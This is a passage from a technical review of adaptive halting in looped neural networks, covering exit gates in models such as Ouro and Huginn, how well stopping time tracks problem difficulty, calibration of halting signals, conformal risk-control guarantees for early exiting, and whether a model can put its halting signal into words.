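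In the other task, the network marks the route through a maze. After training on 9 × 9 and 15 × 15 grids, the best network solved 87% of 19 × 19 mazes and 50% of 25 × 25 mazes, where a single wrong pixel counts as a failure. It took more steps when the correct route was longer, and more on the long routes than it had taken on the mazes in training. Still, half of its answers on the largest mazes were wrong, so the extra steps were not always enough.

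The maze images grow with the grid, from 24 pixels across to 56, so image size gives the network a simple clue to difficulty. PathFinder is the better test because all its images are the same size. But a longer curve still adds segments to the image, and a network could respond to the number of segments without tracking how far it had traced the curve.

Veerabadran and colleagues also tried a convergence rule, which stopped a network once the change in its hidden state fell below a tenth of the first change. The network then did no better than chance on the longer curves and solved only 50% and 21% of the larger mazes. One likely reason is that the output on a maze can stay stable for several steps while it marks no route. But they applied the rule to a different recurrent network, which learned PathFinder in only one of three training runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of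 the stopping rule.

### Addition, one digit at a time

In *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition*, Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee (2026) trained a single-layer looped transformer to add two numbers. They wrote all numbers backwards, so 23 + 18 = 41 became 32 + 81 = 14, and the model produced its answer one digit at a time. A PonderNet-style gate set the number of loops for each digit. The model received no information about digit positions, so it had to work out which digits to add together.

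After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, the model got more than 99% of sums right for numbers of up to 34 digits. Training on numbers of up to 40 digits extended this range to 72 digits. The number of loops grew roughly in proportion to the length of the answer and kept growing beyond the lengths seen in training.

A version that always ran 40 loops learned the training lengths but did much worse on numbers of 21 to 30 digits. Ibrahimli and colleagues infer that adaptive halting helps the model handle longer sums, though they acknowledge that they trained the fixed version only once. Removing the gate also removed PonderNet's training objective, which trains the prediction at every loop. The fixed version may therefore have done worse because its intermediate loops had too little training. That would fit Popescu and colleagues' finding that performance depends on the trajectory as well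 as on where the gate stops.

The model's internal states show more clearly what the gate responds to. Ibrahimli and colleagues decoded the prediction for each digit after every loop. The correct digits became readable in order over successive loops, and the probability of stopping rose only after the correct digit had become readable. This suggests that the gate follows the progress of the computation and not just the length of the sum. The evidence is observational, since nobody has yet changed the internal state to see whether the gate responds.

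Once the earlier digits of a sum are written down, the thirtieth digit takes a person no more work than the third. The model probably uses its extra loops to find the right pair of digits, which is hard without position information. The difficulty rises for this network in particular, and a model given position information might need no extra loops.

### Choosing the depth in advance

A network can match its depth to difficulty without observing its own progress. In *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) built two versions of a looped transformer. One has a halting gate that reads the hidden state after every loop, while the other sets the number of loops for each token before the first loop.

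Two versions of the model, one with a halting gate and one that chose its number of loops in advance, were trained on problems with a known amount of work. These included arithmetic expressions with 3 to 16 operations and graphs in which the model had to find everything that one node depends on. Both versions used more loops on average for larger problems. On text from an artificial language, the version that chose in advance followed difficulty more closely than the one with the halting gate. Its number of loops had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of new grammatical readings that a token made possible, compared with 0.46 for the halting gate.

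A correlation between stopping time and difficulty is therefore weak evidence of self-assessment. Moosa and colleagues measured which features of the graph problems predicted the depth each version used. For the version that chose in advance, the main predictor was the number of connections a node had. For the halting gate, the best predictors described the state of the search, such as how deep into the graph the search had gone. Like the results on addition, this suggests that a gate can follow a computation's progress when it has access to that progress.

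The extra loops often failed to produce correct answers. On 23 standard algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, depth continued to follow problem size, but accuracy fell sharply at sizes missing from the training data, even those between two sizes the model had trained on.

Moosa and colleagues then added both methods to a looped Llama language model and trained it on mathematical text. They tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school word problems that comes in an original version and two harder ones with extra clauses.

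| Version of the problems | Halting gate: accuracy | Average loops | Depth chosen in advance: accuracy | Average loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.7% | 4.11 | 45.7% | 6.06 |
| One extra clause | 23.0% | 4.11 | 24.1% | 6.00 |
| Two extra clauses | 5.1% | 4.00 | 5.8% | 5.98 |

Accuracy fell by almost nine-tenths from the easiest version to the hardest, while the number of loops went down slightly.

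### Eight looped language models

Olszowiec and colleagues found a similar pattern in a wider range of models. They tested four versions of Ouro, in two sizes, each with and without extra training for reasoning. They also tested Huginn, Parcae, Rec-OLMo and LoopUS, which turns an existing Qwen3 model into a looped one. Of these models, only Ouro and LoopUS have exit gates.

Each model first wrote its answers without stopping early. Olszowiec and colleagues then passed the prompt and answer through the model again and used its own output layer to decode a prediction after every loop. They count a token as decided at the first loop after which the top prediction never changes. A decided token matches the final loop's prediction but may still be wrong. Ouro's developers trained it for four loops, but Olszowiec and colleagues ran it for six to see what happens beyond that depth.

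| Model | Loops run | Answer tokens decided at loop 1 | Next-token accuracy, first and last loop | Calibration error, first and last loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 6 | 80% | 53%, 58% | 0.181, 0.087 |
| Ouro 1.4B, reasoning | 6 | 76% | 48%, 46% | 0.132, 0.181 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 6 | 89% | 56%, 60% | 0.164, 0.080 |
| Ouro 2.6B, reasoning | 6 | 85% | 48%, 45% | 0.136, 0.213 |
| LoopUS | 20 | 33% | 24%, 42% | 0.375, 0.096 |
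| Parcae | 8 | 88% | 37%, 40% | 0.054, 0.060 |
| Huginn | 16 | 33% | 45%, 62% | 0.117, 0.079 |
| Rec-OLMo | 16 | 88% | 44%, 45% | 0.086, 0.083 |

In six of the eight models, the first loop determines 76 to 89% of the answer tokens. LoopUS determines only a third in its first loop but 96% by its second. Only Huginn determines them gradually, taking 8 to 11 loops to reach 90%.

The exit gates fire well after the token is decided. Olszowiec and colleagues count a gate as firing at the first loop from which its output stays above 0.5. In the four Ouro models, this happens at loop 4.7 to 5.9 on average, or 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the decision. LoopUS's gate fires at loop 18.7 of 20, 16.6 loops after the decision.

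These delays may overstate how much computation the gates waste in use. Ouro normally stops when the running total of its exit probabilities reaches a threshold, which can happen without the gate firing. If the gate outputs 0.3 at every loop, the total passes 0.5 at the second loop. In the smaller Ouro models, the average firing point is also beyond the fourth loop, and the gate was not trained past that loop.

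A gate that stops late can also be correctly predicting the gain from continuing. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73 to 88% of the change in the output probabilities happens after the token is decided, and the top token's lead over the runner-up keeps growing. If the top token is right, its rising probability lowers the loss, and Ouro's gate learned to predict that reduction in its second stage of training.

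Olszowiec and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty on 270 competition problems from MATH, a benchmark graded from level 1 to level 5. Between the easiest and hardest levels, the number of changes in the top prediction per token differed by less than 0.08 in every model, and the share of tokens whose hidden state settled differed by less than three percentage points. Neither measure is a stopping time, but the gate also hardly responded to difficulty. In the smaller base model of Ouro, the loop at which the gate's output peaked moved only from 4.15 to 4.23, and in the other Ouro models it stayed flat.

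The one exception was Huginn on simple arithmetic. Its top prediction changed 1.3 times per token when the question used one-digit numbers and 1.7 times when it used three-digit numbers. The other seven models showed no such trend, even though the amount of work each question requires is known.

### Accuracy and calibration at each loop

If every loop improved the prediction, a late exit would at least do no harm. Olszowiec and colleagues checked whether every loop did improve the prediction, using the tokens of the prompt, where the true next token is known. The calibration error in the table is for the output layer's top prediction, not for the exit gate.

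The base Ouro models work best at about their training depth. The smaller one reaches its highest accuracy, 60.5%, at loop 3 or 4, and falls to 58.0% by loop 6. Its calibration error drops from 0.181 to a low of 0.057, then rises to 0.087. On MATH prompts, the larger model is best calibrated at loop 3, with an error of 0.034, which rises to 0.053 by loop 6. Ouro seems to have learned a procedure of about four steps from training with four loops, and its results don't keep improving when it runs for longer.

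The reasoning versions usually predict the prompt best at their first or second loop, and they become more overconfident with further loops. In the smaller version, later loops change 9.1% of token predictions from right to wrong and 7.0% from wrong to right. The models' extra training was aimed at writing reasoning, so these results on predicting someone else's text don't show that later loops make the models' own solutions worse.

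Huginn's accuracy and calibration improve until about the tenth loop and then level off. Parcae and Rec-OLMo gain a few points of accuracy in their first loops, but their calibration changes little.

Across the eight models, the prediction for 3 to 11% of prompt tokens is right at some earlier loop but wrong at the last. A majority vote over the loops never beats the best single loop. A signal that identified the right loop to stop at for each token would therefore be useful, even in a model that needs the same number of loops on average for easy and hard problems.

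### A halting effect that came from the readout

Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Cognition Lives*, found that a network can appear to benefit greatly from choosing when to stop, even though the benefit has another source. They trained small transformers of 4 to 6 million parameters to combine a series of rearrangements of five items, using a PonderNet-style gate to decide when to stop, within a limit of 24 steps. They weighted some problems eight times as heavily as others and scored the networks by weighted accuracy.

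The best method that chose the number of steps in advance scored 0.698. When the networks used their own halting, they scored 0.921 with about 9% more computation. This suggests that a network can allocate steps much better by monitoring its progress than by choosing their number in advance.

Arrabal-Campos and colleagues then forced the networks to run each problem for the number of steps their own gate had chosen, rounded to a whole number. Almost all of the networks' advantage disappeared, though it should have remained if good stopping times explained the high score. The networks' own halting had scored 0.430 higher than giving every problem the same number of steps, while the copied stopping times scored only 0.047 higher.

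The other 0.383 came from how the networks produced their answers. With halting on, the output layer received an average of the hidden states from all steps, weighted by the exit distribution. With a forced number of steps, it received only the last hidden state, which it decoded badly because it had trained only on averages. When Arrabal-Campos and colleagues used the same readout for both versions, forcing the stopping time did not hurt performance.

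A fairer test kept the averaging but gave each problem another problem's exit distribution. This left the total computation unchanged but moved the expected stopping time by 1.44 steps on average. The score fell by 0.0011, with a 95% interval from 0.0003 to 0.0019. A second shuffle lowered it by 0.0006, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The learned exit distributions scored 0.267 higher than a flat average with the same mean number of steps. The gate had learned a useful general pattern of weights, but adjusting that pattern to each problem added almost nothing.

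The finding applies to networks that average their hidden states and train the output layer on the average. Banino and colleagues' PonderNet doesn't average them, so the artifact doesn't undermine its parity result. ACT does, as do Veerabadran and colleagues' image networks. The image networks' stopping times would still rise with path length, but comparing their accuracy with that of a network forced to stop at a single step could produce the same artifact.

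The gain of 0.047 from copied stopping times also shows that they contained some information about which problems needed more steps. Problem length alone was more useful, raising the score from 0.467 to 0.546. In Wu and colleagues' language model, shuffling the stopping times among tokens also had a small effect. Stopping time can therefore partly follow difficulty without affecting the results much.

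### Hard problems made of easy tokens

The favourable and unfavourable results measure difficulty on different scales. In the addition study, each digit of the answer is a separate task that the model has to finish inside the loop. A solution to a MATH problem can run to hundreds of tokens, but even a hard problem's solution may contain few hard tokens, because most of them complete a word, repeat a number or follow from the grammar.

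*LoopCD* (2026) supports this account. It classifies about 89% of the tokens that Huginn generates as easy, using the scores that the model assigns to them during its loops. Hard tokens make up roughly 10 to 15% of a solution and are more common in wrong solutions than in right ones. Replacing up to five tokens in correct solutions with other likely candidates reduced accuracy much more when the replaced tokens were hard.

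Suppose an easy token needs one loop and a hard token needs four. Suppose also that the solution to an easy problem has 200 tokens, 10% of them hard, and the solution to a difficult problem has 600 tokens, 15% of them hard. The average rises only from 1.30 loops per token to 1.45, but the total rises from 260 loops to 870. An experimenter who looked only at the average would see almost no response to difficulty, although the model did more than three times as much work.

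Most of that increase comes from the length of the solution. A language model can write down an intermediate result and continue from there, so a harder problem may lead it to write more steps of about the same difficulty. The synthetic tasks mostly rule out this explanation. Moosa and colleagues, for example, removed the written working from their algorithmic tasks, so the model had to do all the computation inside the loop.

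Varying the number of loops from token to token helps language models. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Ouro and Huginn were more accurate at every average depth when each token could exit at its own loop than when all tokens ran the same number of loops. *Think-at-Hard* (2025) reports that most tokens are already right after the first pass, and that further loops can make some of them wrong. Its model, which loops only on selected tokens, scored 3.8 to 4.4% higher than an Ouro-style model trained on the same data, with 93% fewer loops.

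Choosing the number of loops for each question has been less successful. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained a probe on the hidden states of a reasoning version of Ouro and gave more loops to the questions that the probe marked as hard. This did not improve the answers. Further training had fixed that model's depth at four loops, so it may have been unable to use more.

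A network may gain nothing from more loops on a problem that people find hard. On the hardest version of GSM-Symbolic, Moosa and colleagues' model got 5.8% of the questions right both with about six loops per token and with a fixed eight. If difficulty is the number of steps before the answer stops improving, these questions were no more difficult for that model than those in the easier versions, and a flat stopping time was appropriate.

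### How to separate the explanations

One experiment could test several of these explanations together. A looped model would answer the same graded mathematics problems twice, once immediately and once after writing out its reasoning. With all loops running, the experimenter would record the loop at which each token's loss stops falling and compare it with the loop at which the gate would have stopped.

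If written reasoning does the extra work that harder problems require, stopping time should rise with problem difficulty when the model has to answer immediately, and stay nearly flat when it can write first. If averaging over tokens hides the effect of a few hard ones, harder problems should contain more tokens that benefit from late loops, and the gate should allow more loops on those tokens. A gate that doesn't respond to difficulty would stop at the same point even where later loops clearly lower the loss. The comparison should include only problems that the model can solve at some depth, because extra loops may not help on the others.

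The arithmetic questions in Olszowiec and colleagues' study come close to a test without written reasoning. Seven of the eight models showed no trend on these questions, which is evidence against written reasoning being the whole explanation. But sums of one to three digits may be too easy to require more loops, and the averages include every token of the reply, not just the digits of the answer.

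The problems would also need to be the same length at every level of difficulty, so that the gate couldn't respond to size alone. Han, Lu and colleagues (2026) did the equivalent for images in *AdaLoop*, drawing every test picture at 448 × 448 pixels while varying the number of objects, the length of the paths and how often they crossed. A gate might still have learned which kinds of token usually need more loops. A second model could test for this by trying to predict the stopping time from the text alone, before any looping, much as Moosa and colleagues' advance version does. There would be evidence that the gate was following the computation itself only if the part of the stopping time that this model failed to predict still matched where further loops lowered the loss.

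## Evidence on whether halting signals are calibrated

A gate could always stop at the best possible loop and still not indicate how likely the answer is to be right. Interpreting its output as a probability of being right requires comparing it with the correct answers, but research on early stopping more often compares it with the answer the full computation would have given. Under that comparison, a network that stops at loop 2 with the answer it would have reached at loop 4 counts as successful, even if that answer is wrong. The halting heads of HRM and TRM are exceptions because they are trained on labels of correctness.

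### Stable answers and right answers

Xinyue Luo and Fei Yu separate the two properties in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*. Between step $t$ and the last step $T$, let $N_{WC}$ be the number of answers that change from wrong to right, $N_{CW}$ the number that change from right to wrong, and $N_{WW}$ the number that change from one wrong answer to another. Over $N$ questions,

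$$\text{accuracy}_T - \text{accuracy}_t = \frac{N_{WC} - N_{CW}}{N}, \qquad \text{disagreement} = \frac{N_{WC} + N_{CW} + N_{WW}}{N}$$

Corrections and new errors cancel out in the first quantity. The second adds them together and also counts switches from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect the first.

Luo and Yu ran Huginn for 32 steps on 128 questions from MMLU and 128 from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. They took the model's answer from the probabilities it gave to the option labels. Their counts give the following figures:

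| Step | MMLU answers that match the final one | Of these, right | ARC-Challenge answers that match the final one | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67 | 20 (30%) | 27 | 4 (15%) |
| 8 | 72 | 26 (36%) | 51 | 6 (12%) |
| 16 | 108 | 40 (37%) | 99 | 18 (18%) |
| 24 | 120 | 43 (36%) | 117 | 24 (21%) |

At step 24, a signal that perfectly predicted agreement with the final answer would be close to 1 on nearly every question, but only about a third of the MMLU answers and a fifth of the ARC-Challenge answers at that step were right. The gap is unusually large because Huginn did badly under this scoring method. Its final accuracy was 34% on MMLU and 21% on ARC-Challenge, where guessing would give about 25%.

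Stability also depends on how the experimenter reads the answer. On 32 questions each from ARC-Challenge and MMLU, Luo and Yu scored the full text of each option instead of its label, and left the list of options out of the prompt. The share of intermediate answers that disagreed with the final one fell from 34% to 6% on ARC-Challenge and from 36% to 7% on MMLU. The number of correct answers rose from 8 to 14 on ARC-Challenge and from 10 to 15 on MMLU, but with so few questions these increases could be due to chance.

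For the smaller Ouro model, answers from the first three loops matched the fourth-loop answer 69% of the time on MMLU and 73% on ARC-Challenge. Luo and Yu count changes between right and wrong answers only for Huginn, so these figures don't show how often Ouro's matching answers were right.

### Confidence from loop to loop

In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) measured this for a model built on Ouro. They froze the smaller Ouro model, added small trainable layers, and trained them to give a probability to each declared option after each of eight loops. On 10,027 test questions from 59 sources, accuracy rose from 58.4% after one loop to 72.0% after eight.

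About 57% of the answers never changed after the first loop, and 82% of these were right. Of the answers that last changed at loop 8, only 36% were right. How early an answer settles therefore helps predict whether it is right, at least partly because easy questions settle early. But nearly a fifth of the answers that never changed were wrong, and 61% of the model's final errors had been wrong at every loop.

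The extra loops raised confidence whether or not the answer was right. Between the first loop and the eighth, average confidence rose from 0.77 to 0.87 on right answers and from 0.57 to 0.66 on wrong ones. The AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones improved only from 0.76 to 0.80. Calibration error fell from 0.105 to 0.082 at loop 3, then climbed to 0.093 as confidence kept rising after most answers had stopped changing. Averaging the probabilities from all eight loops cut calibration error to 0.044 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

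Gan and colleagues also tested Ouro's original gate, which their training had left unchanged. Stopping when its running total passed 0.5 kept accuracy at 72.0% with an average of 4.5 loops, saving nearly half the computation. But the gate responded only weakly to whether a question could be answered. It ran for 4.2 loops on questions that all three comparison models got right, 4.8 on questions that none of them got right, and 5.0 on 382 questions from which the deciding evidence was missing. A gate that kept running until the answer was probably right would have run much longer on those 382, since they had no right answer.

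### A probe that predicts stability

*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* uses a logistic regression probe, fitted to the smaller Ouro model, to predict stability directly. The probe made one stopping decision per multiple-choice question, after any of the first three of four loops. Mahesh Reddy Pagadala compared it with Ouro's gate and an untrained KL rule.

Pagadala chose the thresholds on development questions and fixed the main analysis before running it once on 8,517 sealed questions. Of the two threshold rules described earlier, the lenient one limits the estimated accuracy loss to one point, and the strict one also limits the upper end of the estimate's uncertainty range. Each rule selects the threshold that saves the most loops while staying within its limits.

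The table gives the percentage of loops saved on the sealed questions, followed by the accuracy lost in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Lenient rule, probe | Lenient rule, gate | Strict rule, probe | Strict rule, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 30.5 / 1.13 | 40.3 / 1.57 | 15.7 / 0.17 | 13.6 / 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.7 / 1.10 | 35.9 / 1.20 | 28.2 / 0.60 | 16.1 / −0.10 |
| HellaSwag | 35.1 / 1.07 | 31.6 / 0.67 | 27.9 / 0.40 | 26.2 / 0.13 |
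| Average | 33.7 / 1.10 | 35.9 / 1.15 | 23.9 / 0.39 | 18.6 / 0.08 |

On average, the gate leads by 2.2 points under the lenient rule and the probe leads by 5.3 points under the strict one, because each rule picks different thresholds for the same signals. The gate's lead comes from OpenBookQA, where it exceeded the accuracy budget by more than half a point. Five of the six thresholds chosen under the lenient rule exceeded the budget on the sealed questions. The probe's lead comes mostly from CommonsenseQA and is partly due to the probe using more of its budget.

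Early stopping corrects some answers and makes others wrong, which may help explain the reversal. Five corrections and five new errors cancel in the net loss of accuracy, but they widen its uncertainty range, which only the strict rule takes into account. In a later analysis of development data, Pagadala compared the gate and the probe at the same saving of 20%. Compared with running all four loops, stopping by the gate changed whether the answer was right on 3.3 questions in 100, and stopping by the probe did so on 1.3. This explanation is incomplete because the KL rule caused more such changes than the gate but still saved almost as many loops as the probe under the strict rule.

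The chosen thresholds also show that the signals are far from being probabilities with a fixed meaning. On OpenBookQA, the lenient rule set the threshold for the gate's running total at 0.000019. Taken as a probability, this means the model stopped when the cumulative chance of stopping reached about one in 50,000, yet accuracy fell by less than two points. The gate was trained to make decisions about single tokens in ordinary text, so this task was outside its training. Under the strict rule, the KL thresholds ranged from 0.00027 on HellaSwag to 0.037 on CommonsenseQA, a factor of more than 100.

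Pagadala then tested the methods on two benchmarks not used in development, with one threshold for each method. The probe's threshold was 0.961. On PIQA, which covers everyday physical reasoning, the probe saved 31% of the loops and lost 0.71 points of accuracy. On Social IQa, which covers social situations, it stopped 1,785 of 1,930 questions at loop 2, and accuracy fell from 43.3% to 40.1%, a loss of 3.26 points against a budget of one. The gate stayed within the budget on Social IQa but saved only 3% of the loops.

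The model stopped on all but two of the Social IQa questions with an estimated stability of at least 96%, although only 40% of its answers were right. The estimates were probably too high even as predictions of stability. If they had been calibrated, no more than about 3.9% of the answers should have changed in later loops. The net loss in accuracy from stopping early means that at least 63 answers (3.3%) would have changed from wrong to right, and changes from right to wrong or between wrong answers would probably bring the total above 3.9%.

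### How to guarantee a limit on the loss

The strict rule is a sensible precaution, but it has no formal guarantee. It searches up to 204 combinations of threshold and maximum depth per benchmark, and the more combinations it tries, the more likely one is to pass by luck. On the sealed questions, four of the nine upper bounds Pagadala reports for the probe, the gate and a fixed depth were above one point.

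Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, deal with this by treating each threshold as a hypothesis to test. The user chooses a loss, such as 1 when the early answer differs from the full model's and 0 otherwise, and the risk $R(\lambda)$ of a threshold $\lambda$ is its average loss over all possible questions. The hypothesis to reject is that this risk exceeds a limit $\alpha$. If the observed risk on $n$ calibration questions is $r$, below $\alpha$, one valid p-value is

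$$p = \exp\left(-n\left[r\ln\frac{r}{\alpha} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-\alpha}\right]\right)$$

Suppose the limit is 5% and there are 1,000 calibration questions. A threshold with an observed risk of 3% has a p-value of 0.008, and one with an observed risk of 4% has 0.32. If the user accepts a 10% chance of error, the first threshold passes and the second fails, although both observed risks are below the limit.

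Testing many thresholds requires a correction. Dividing the 10% among 50 thresholds would leave 0.2% for each, and even the threshold with 3% would fail. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this by testing in a fixed order, from the thresholds most likely to be safe to the riskiest, and stopping at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 10%, provided the user chooses the order without looking at the calibration data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error, every threshold that passes has a true risk of at most $\alpha$. CALM uses this procedure to choose its thresholds.

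*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) makes a weaker promise, that the risk stays below a limit $\epsilon$ on average over possible calibration sets. The user takes the lowest threshold whose observed risk $\hat{R}$ satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss on one question. With $B = 1$, 100 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, the observed risk can be at most 4.05%. With a limit of 1% it can be at most 0.01%, so a single lost question is too many. With 1,000 questions and the same limit, nine lost questions are acceptable.

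The original proof requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss on any question. This condition fails whenever later steps turn a right answer into a wrong one. Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fast yet Safe* that it's enough for later exits to be better on average. They measure risk as the early exit's loss minus the full model's loss. For a stronger guarantee, they compute an upper confidence bound $\hat{R}^+(\lambda)$, which lies above the true risk with probability $1-\delta$, and choose the lowest threshold $\lambda$ such that the bound is below $\epsilon$ at $\lambda$ and at every stricter threshold. Unlike the version in CALM, theirs lets questions on which the early exit beats the last one offset questions on which it does worse, and it saved more computation under the same guarantee. On ImageNet, with 100 calibration images and a limit of five percentage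 points, their networks ran about 61% fewer layers under the guarantee that holds on average, and 46% fewer under the high-probability one.

Later exits aren't always better on average. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found risks that both rose and fell as the threshold increased, across many models and datasets. It used *Learn then Test*, which does not assume that later exits are better on average. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes another solution, which replaces each loss with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. The guarantee then holds, but the procedure is more cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves that the guarantee depends on the stability of the procedure that picks the threshold, and that monotone losses are one way to ensure that stability.

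### What the guarantee leaves out

These guarantees limit how much accuracy early stopping can lose compared with the full computation. If the full model is right 43% of the time, a one-point guarantee means the early-stopping model is right at least about 42% of the time. The guarantee doesn't give a probability for any single answer, so someone who receives an answer at loop 2 can't tell whether its chance of being right is 30% or 95%.

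Jazbec and colleagues also point out that their guarantee holds only on average over all questions, not for each exit. If a tenth of the questions stop at loop 1 and accuracy drops ten points on those but stays the same on the rest, the overall loss is one point and the guarantee holds. They can apply the same method to the quality of the probabilities, using the squared distance between the probabilities and the outcome as the loss. But they still measure this loss relative to the last exit, so an early exit can pass while being as overconfident as the full model.

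The calibration questions must also come from the same source as the questions the model will later answer. Jazbec and colleagues leave changes in the data to future work. A formal procedure applied to Pagadala's development questions would have been no more informative about Social IQa than the heuristic was.

Researchers have since applied these methods to models that reason in text. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) treats stopping a chain of reasoning as conceptually the same problem as choosing an exit. According to *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), *Conformal Thinking* found no signal that was the most efficient at every level of risk. Similarly, Pagadala's preferred method depended on the threshold rule. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* compares each adaptive rule with a fixed token budget that has passed the same risk test, to avoid crediting the rule with savings that a fixed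 limit would also have delivered.

### What recalibration can repair

If a halting signal ranks questions correctly but its values are wrong, one can relabel the values. Suppose a signal takes three values, each on 100 questions. The last column describes a new kind of question not used for the relabelling.

| Signal | Right answers | Value after recalibration | Right answers on the new questions |
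|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5% | 0.05 | 2% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 0.50 | 20% |
| 0.30 | 98% | 0.98 | 60% |

The original halting signal is far too low when read as the probability that an answer is right, with a calibration error of 0.37. It still ranks right answers above wrong ones very well, with an AUC of 0.91. Recalibration replaces each value with the observed share of right answers, which brings the calibration error on these questions to zero. It doesn't change the order of the values, so the AUC stays at 0.91 and the signal saves no more computation than before.

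Recalibration can't separate questions that have the same signal. The middle group might contain 50 questions the network has already answered correctly and 50 it has answered wrongly and would still get wrong with more computation. A signal that estimates the gain from continuing would be the same for all 100, because continuing wouldn't improve any of the answers. Recalibration would then give each question a value of 0.50, which is perfectly calibrated for the group, although the correct values are 1 for the first 50 and 0 for the rest.

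Recalibration also may not carry over to new data. On the new questions, the recalibrated values have an error of 0.24 even though the AUC is still 0.82. Ouro's gate can shift in a comparable way. When Olszowiec and colleagues added noise to the larger model's runs, the share of tokens with a gate output above 0.5 in the later loops fell from 53–61% to 22–48% at high noise levels, although the predictions became more confident and more stable. In the smaller model, the share at the fourth loop rose. A conversion from gate output to confidence fitted without noise would probably have been inaccurate for both models.

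None of these studies of Ouro compares the gate's output with the share of correct answers at each output value, which would be necessary to recalibrate the gate.

### Why calibrated exits can still stop badly

Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, argue that calibration alone is not enough for a network that stops when it is confident. If no exit will classify an input correctly, accurate confidence stays low and the network runs to the end without reaching a correct answer, as TRM does on a puzzle it can't solve.

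An exit that gives every input the same confidence can be calibrated, but any threshold on that confidence stops either every input or none. If every exit instead gave the true probability of each answer for each input, all the exits would be identical and the later ones would be useless. Extra computation helps only if later exits distinguish inputs that earlier ones treat alike, and a calibration score computed separately for each exit can't measure whether they do.

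Kubaty and colleagues propose a different target for exit $m$, where $\hat{y}_m$ is its answer and $y$ the right one:

$$s_m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_m = y, \text{ or if no later exit gives } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With the original network frozen, a small additional network at each exit learns to predict this target from the five highest class probabilities at that exit and the probabilities of the same classes at earlier exits. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of three image classifiers using about a quarter of the full computation, with the calibration error in brackets.

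| Network | Original | Recalibrated | Trained on the new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | 71.4 (0.21) | 71.9 (0.02) | 73.3 (0.15) |
| ViT-Small, ImageNet | 39.7 (0.16) | 39.4 (0.02) | 40.2 (0.15) |
| EfficientNet-B2, ImageNet | 34.0 (0.18) | 33.7 (0.02) | 34.5 (0.15) |

Recalibration nearly eliminated the calibration error, but at this budget it lowered accuracy in two of the three networks. With half the full computation, recalibration raised accuracy in all three by 0.3 to 1.0 points, but the new target still did better.

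Kubaty and colleagues also made MSDNet overconfident on purpose by changing the temperature, a number that sharpens or flattens the output probabilities. The overconfident version achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than the calibrated one. With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change which inputs have the highest top probability and therefore stop first. For example, an image with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 initially stops before one with 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, so the top values become 0.51 and 0.57, and the second image stops first. Temperature scaling can therefore help or hurt early stopping for reasons unrelated to whether the probabilities are accurate.

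The new target treats a right answer at the next exit the same as one at the last exit, although the last exit takes more computation to reach, and the tests cover only image classifiers. Under this target, the stopping estimate also can't be read as confidence in the answer, because on a question the network can't answer correctly at any exit, a well-calibrated stopping estimate is close to 1 even though well-calibrated confidence in the answer would be close to 0.

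## Whether a model can put its halting signal into words

People who stop working on a problem can usually give a reason, even if they partly invent it. A looped model's exit gate produces only a number, and the model can describe that number only if information about it gets from the gate, or from the hidden state the gate reads, to the tokens the model writes afterwards.

### From the gate to later tokens

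Ouro has no direct way to put its halting signal into words. In the design Zhu and colleagues describe, the gate's output $\lambda_t$ goes only to the stopping rule, not to any layer of the network.

Later tokens can use information from the hidden state itself. For example, the state $h_2$ at the end of loop 2 becomes the input to loop 3, where the first layer computes two lists of numbers from it, a key and a value, and saves both in the KV cache. Attention, the part of a transformer that lets one token use information from others, compares a later token's query with the saved keys and mixes the values whose keys match best. Ouro keeps a separate cache for each loop, so later tokens can read this key and value during their own third loop.

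The gate only takes a weighted sum of the entries of $h_2$, so a later layer could compute nearly the same sum from the saved values. That layer would need to have learned something close to the gate's weights, and nothing in Ouro's training rewards that.

If the model stops after loop 2, no third loop runs to cache $h_2$, the state that the gate used to halt the model. Later tokens can then reach only the inputs to loop 2's layers, the last of which is one layer before $h_2$. This may not matter much, because each layer adds to the state it receives instead of replacing it.

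A model could also learn to use skipped loops to infer how many steps an earlier token took. A token that stopped at loop 2 has no entries in the caches of loops 3 and 4, and such gaps affect later tokens, as the jump in perplexity in Yu and colleagues' models showed.

Ouro's released code runs every loop and uses the gate only to choose which loop's prediction to print. Suppose a user raises the threshold $q$ from 0.5 to 0.9 for a single token, and this moves the exit from loop 2 to loop 3. If both loops predict the same token, the text and the caches are identical, and so is everything the model computes afterwards, including any report about when it halted. At most, the model could reconstruct the gate's outputs from saved states and guess the threshold, which is set outside the network.

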